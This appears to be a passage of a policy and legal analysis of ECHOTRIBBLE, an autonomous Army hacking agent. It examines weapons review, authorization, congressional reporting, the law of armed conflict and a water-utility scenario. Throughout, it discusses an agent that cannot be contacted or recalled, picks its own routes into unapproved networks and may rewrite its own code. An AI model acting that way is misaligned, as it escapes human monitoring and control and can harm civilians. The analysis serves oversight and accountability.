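On a plain reading, an agent that nobody can contact is not controllable in this sense. The Army could reply that an expiry date and a built-in check are forms of control, but neither lets anyone monitor the agent. This is probably the strongest objection to the air-gap requirement that can be drawn from current US policy. The rule is hard to enforce, however, because nobody outside the government can sue over a breach of the memorandum, and the same text directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers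 to rapid deployment".

### The Army's legal review

Pentagon policy requires a lawyer to review every weapon the military acquires. Army Regulation 27-53 gives this job to the Judge Advocate General, the service's senior uniformed lawyer. US military lawyers generally treat something as a weapon if its purpose is to injure, damage, destroy or disable people or property.

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires a legal review of weapons that use cyber capabilities, but not every cyber capability is a weapon. A program that only copied files from an enemy's server might not count as a weapon. ECHOTRIBBLE almost certainly would, because its stated purpose is to neutralize targets.

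Reviewers ask whether the law bans the weapon outright, whether it would cause needless suffering, and whether it is inherently indiscriminate, meaning nobody could aim it at a military target and control its effects. Only the last question is likely to be a problem for ECHOTRIBBLE. The manual gives the example of a destructive virus built to spread uncontrollably through civilian internet systems, which would be illegal in any circumstances.

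A self-copying agent with a working target check would probably pass the review, which tests whether a weapon can be used lawfully, not how often it would go wrong. The review is therefore a weak safeguard against ordinary errors. A weapon that attacked the wrong computer on one mission in 50 might still be legal to own, and lawyers would then have to advise on each operation.

Later changes are harder to deal with. A modified weapon normally needs another review if the change affects its intended use or expected effects. Engineers who give a shell a larger warhead know that its effects have changed, but if they replace the AI model in a modular agent, the agent may behave very differently even though its intended use stays the same. OpenAI's older and newer models, for example, behaved very differently in AISI's Zero Energy test.

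The Army could solve this by treating every new model as a modified weapon, but no known paper commits it to that. If a model wrote new versions of the software during a mission, lawyers could review only the process that produced them, and they would need test results from that process to say anything useful about its effects.

### Who can authorize a mission

A successful review would allow the Army to have the weapon, but not to use it at will. The basic authority for military hacking is section 394 of Title 10 of the US Code, in which Congress affirmed that the secretary of defense may conduct cyber operations "when appropriately authorized", including secret ones and ones outside a war. Congress also classed secret military cyber operations as a "traditional military activity", so the president does not have to sign the formal finding that the law requires for covert action, the kind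 of secret operation usually associated with the CIA.

The statute does not specify who must give the authorization. Presidential rules determine that, and they are mostly secret. A 2012 directive by President Barack Obama, leaked the following year, required the president's approval for operations likely to have "significant consequences". Trump replaced it in 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which is still classified. In 2020 the Pentagon's general counsel, Paul Ney, said the memorandum allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the secretary of defense for time-sensitive operations. President Joe Biden reportedly revised the rules in 2022 but left the Pentagon with broad powers. It is not publicly known what has changed since then, or whether the rules mention autonomous software.

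ARCYBER would normally receive its orders through Cyber Command, which answers to the secretary. A request for approval would describe the target, the expected effect and the risks. This process works well when operators choose each step, because they can stop and ask before going beyond what their superiors approved. An agent that chooses its own route might enter a company's network in a third country that nobody had mentioned in the request. The secretary could approve a class of routes in advance, but would then be approving intrusions into networks without knowing who owned them or where they were.

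### What Congress would learn

Section 396 of Title 10 requires the Pentagon to give the congressional defense committees the combined results of its legal reviews of cyber weapons every quarter, and to notify them within 48 hours after using a cyber weapon that has passed a review. These reports and notices would be the best outside check on ECHOTRIBBLE, but the public probably wouldn't see them.

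Section 395 requires the Pentagon to report "sensitive" operations, whether or not they involve a weapon, again within 48 hours. It applies mainly to operations against a country or terrorist group that the United States is not openly fighting. The operation must also carry a medium or high risk of a problem such as collateral damage, political retaliation or unwanted detection, unless the secretary decides to report it anyway. The Pentagon does not need to report training exercises held with the consent of everyone affected, and covert action has its own reporting rules.

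Both deadlines are poorly suited to an agent that seldom reports back. Suppose ECHOTRIBBLE disables a target on an air-gapped network nine days after the Army releases it. If the 48 hours run from the release, the notice to the committees cannot describe the result. If they run from the effect, the Army may not know that they have begun. The risk ratings have a similar weakness because officials estimate them before the operation, when they do not know the agent's route. Neither section prevents the Pentagon from sending one notice at release and another when it learns the outcome.

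### The law of armed conflict

In a war, the Army would have to follow the same rules when using ECHOTRIBBLE as when using a missile. The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that states many of these rules most fully, but it accepts that much of their substance binds all countries. Pentagon policy is to follow the basic principles of these rules in military operations outside a war as well.

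The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at military objectives. An object qualifies if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying, capturing or neutralizing it would bring a definite military advantage. The treaty's definition includes neutralization, so the program's vocabulary is less unusual in law than it sounds. A civilian computer can become a military objective if the enemy uses it for military purposes.

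Even when a target is lawful, the rule of proportionality forbids commanders to attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. There is no formula for weighing the two. Lawyers judge the decision by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time, so a bad outcome does not by itself prove a violation.

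Commanders must also take feasible precautions. They must try to verify the target, choose methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. The duty to suspend is the hardest to meet with an agent that nobody can recall, because a hospital could take over a military server during the weeks the agent spends in a network. The longer the agent can run, the stronger the case that a time limit is a legal precaution as well as good engineering.

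### Whether deleting data is an attack

Most of these rules, including proportionality, apply to an "attack", which the treaty defines as an act of violence against the adversary. Lawyers disagree about whether using software that causes no physical damage counts as an attack. This dispute covers both of ECHOTRIBBLE's known effects, temporarily disabling a system and deleting something from it.

In the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a group of international law experts set out how existing law applies to hacking. The manual defines a cyber attack fairly narrowly, as an operation that can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. The experts disagreed about whether making a system stop working counts as damage. Most thought it did if someone had to replace physical parts to fix the system, and some would also have counted cases where someone had to reinstall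 the operating system. Most also thought that data was not an "object", because nobody can see or touch it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) reads the law more broadly. It argues that an operation designed to disable a computer during an armed conflict is an attack, whatever the method. It also argues that leaving essential civilian data unprotected would defeat the purpose of the law, because deleting tax or medical records can hurt civilians more than destroying some buildings.

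Governments have taken positions across this range.

| Position | Disabling a system for a time | Deleting civilian data |
|---|---|---|
| Most *Tallinn Manual* experts | Usually not an attack, unless it needs new parts | Not an attack unless it causes damage elsewhere |
| ICRC | An attack | The law should protect essential data |
| France | An attack, even if reversible | The law protects civilian content data |
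| Germany | Can be an attack without physical damage | Harm to stored information can count |
| Israel | Not an attack without physical damage | Data is not an object |
| United States | Temporary or reversible effects suggest it is not an attack | No clear general position |

The American position would give the Army considerable freedom. Under the US manual, briefly disrupting communications is generally not an attack. If ECHOTRIBBLE shut down a civilian office server for an hour, US lawyers could conclude that the proportionality rule did not apply, while French lawyers could conclude that it did. Such a disagreement would matter in a joint operation with France.

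The French and Red Cross readings seem better suited to this kind of weapon. Whether a shutdown is reversible depends on the owner's backups and staff, which an attacker often won't know about, so treating a "temporary" effect as less than an attack relies on a guess. The practical argument for the narrower reading is that if every brief interruption counted as an attack, militaries might have to treat trivial nuisances the same way as bombings, or might choose a bomb because hacking had lost its legal advantage.

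Despite the dispute, civilians still have some protection in operations below the threshold. The US manual requires a military reason for destroying enemy property and directs forces to avoid unnecessary harm to civilians. Hospitals have broader protection, because the law requires armed forces to respect medical services as well as refrain from attacking them.

### An enemy server inside a foreign utility

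Suppose the United States is at war, and the enemy directs its hackers from a server inside a civilian water company in enemy territory. ECHOTRIBBLE finds the server and shuts it down, which also stops the company's water pumps.

The server is a lawful target because of how the enemy uses it, but the company's other computers are not, unless the enemy uses them too. If the enemy's program runs on the machine that controls the pumps, that machine is a military objective, but the commander still has to weigh the expected loss of water against the advantage of stopping the hackers. The commander also has to consider deleting only the enemy's program, if that is feasible and would achieve the same result.

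This case mostly avoids the dispute over what counts as an "attack". Even on the narrow view, the shutdown is an attack if someone could reasonably expect it to burst a pipe, flood a building or make people ill, though it began as a temporary effect on a computer. If the pumps switched safely to manual control, the lawyers in the table would disagree.

The case is harder if nobody knew about the pumps. An honest mistake about the facts is not normally a violation if the commander took feasible precautions. With ECHOTRIBBLE, the argument would be about the decision to release it. Did the commander know that the software might pass through utilities? Did the software have a rule against disabling industrial equipment, and had anyone tested that rule? If the answer to the last two questions was no, the commander's lack of knowledge would be a poor defense, since the Army had chosen a weapon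 that would make the decision without that information. The software cannot be guilty, and the United States would remain responsible for what its forces did with it.

The treaty also specifically bars armed forces from disabling drinking water installations in order to deny water to civilians, but that rule would not cover an accident. If the utility were in a neutral country, or there were no war, the utility's home country could complain that the United States had violated its sovereignty or, if the damage were serious enough, had used force against it.

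### The same server in the United States

Hyrum Anderson's example put the enemy server in an American utility, where domestic law matters much more. Section 394 lets the military defend the country against foreign hackers, but it does not clearly authorize soldiers to disable a US company's computer. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches of private property, including computers. The Posse Comitatus Act generally bars the Army from enforcing civilian law, although the Army could argue that stopping a foreign military is defense and not law enforcement. The main federal law against hacking exempts authorized work by law enforcement and intelligence agencies but does not name the armed forces in that exemption.

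It would be simpler for the Army to ask the utility for permission or pass the information to the FBI, which got a court's approval before it removed malware from routers that Volt Typhoon had infected. Either would be safer than releasing an agent, because the utility's staff could first put the pumps under manual control.

A deliberate Army operation against a US utility is therefore unlikely. An accident is easier to imagine, because an agent released abroad could follow a network connection into the United States without detecting that it had crossed the border. The utility could seek compensation under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for negligence. But the act excludes claims over policy decisions that the law leaves to officials' judgment and claims arising from wartime combat by the armed forces. The government would probably rely on one or both exceptions.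 A foreign utility would have even less chance of compensation, because the act also excludes claims that arise in another country.

### How well the checks work

Outsiders have little evidence of how thoroughly the Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a spokesperson would not discuss how the directive's review process applied to any particular weapon. Even if the directive's next version covered cyber tools, the public might not learn whether the Pentagon had reviewed ECHOTRIBBLE under it.

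The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's wider effort to make its AI systems safe and trustworthy. The office of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) leads this work, and the military services and commands carry out most of it.

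Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* that the Pentagon's AI oversight office had filled only three of 10 authorized positions by February 2026. The office told auditors it was unlikely to fill the others during a reorganization, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 and still had no charter. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan were unfinished.

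The auditors also surveyed ten parts of the military, including the Army and Cyber Command, about one AI project each. According to Bot Mutiny, nine had at least taken steps to set up an oversight body. The Marine Corps reported that the tools for Responsible AI were not available on classified systems, and the Air Force complained that proprietary models were not transparent. Both problems could affect ECHOTRIBBLE, whose developers would probably have to do much of their testing on classified systems and might use a commercial model. But GAO did not assess ECHOTRIBBLE, and ten chosen projects cannot represent the 378 that the Pentagon had counted by February. The Pentagon accepted the audit's two recommendations, to give the council a charter and to deal with the staff shortage.

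The missing staff are supposed to supply the methods and guidance that smaller programs lack, though they would have no role in approving a cyber attack. A three-person office can give Army testers little help in deciding how many trials are enough for an agent that can rewrite its own plan.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also ordered the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office cut from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, though its staffing later partly recovered. In a separate audit, GAO warned that the office would struggle to oversee testing effectively if the shortage continued. The office concentrates on the largest programs and others that the Pentagon assigns to it, so it might never have examined a small Army prototype anyway, but the cuts make it less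 likely that anyone outside the Army will.

### Bills in Congress and talks at the UN

Congress is considering stricter rules than the directive's, but none is known to deal specifically with autonomous cyber weapons. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes the version of the annual defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law and require autonomous weapons to allow human supervision, have a way to stop them, send their controllers adequate monitoring data, and record how they select targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses.

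If those rules covered hacking tools, an agent that deleted itself on an air-gapped network would struggle to comply. If the Senate copied the directive's scope along with its review process, the rules would not apply to ECHOTRIBBLE. Liang mentions no provision on cyber weapons in the Senate bill or in the House committee's version, which mainly tells the Pentagon to update its own policy. When the article appeared in the summer, it was uncertain whether Congress would pass the proposals.

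A law already in force may apply to the program indirectly. The previous year's defense act requires a standard way of assessing the AI models that the Pentagon uses, according to LawAI, a research group. These assessments could produce useful information about the model inside an agent, but they would not show how the agent behaves with its tools and triggers.

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, also pressed the Pentagon in a June letter about the 90-day rewrite of Directive 3000.09. Gallego (2026) questioned whether anyone had analyzed the risks properly in so short a time, and asked how the new version would prevent autonomous weapons from firing on US troops. He also warned that an adversary might trigger accidents by manipulating hastily fielded systems. That concern would apply to a hacking agent too, since an adversary could plant false evidence to make the software mistake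 a civilian computer for its target.

Countries discuss autonomous weapons and hacking in separate talks at the United Nations, and neither set of talks focuses mainly on autonomous hacking tools. A group of government experts has spent years on lethal autonomous weapons. The Cove, an Australian Army website, refers to a joint statement that 42 countries made to this group in September 2025. Even if the group's work led to a treaty on lethal weapons, the treaty might not cover software that deletes files.

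The talks on hacking have produced voluntary norms for peacetime, and in July 2025 countries agreed to continue the talks in a permanent forum. Under one of the norms, countries should not conduct cyber operations that violate international law and intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure, which would include a water utility. This norm would be of limited help to a utility that an autonomous agent disabled by mistake, because it covers only intentional damage.
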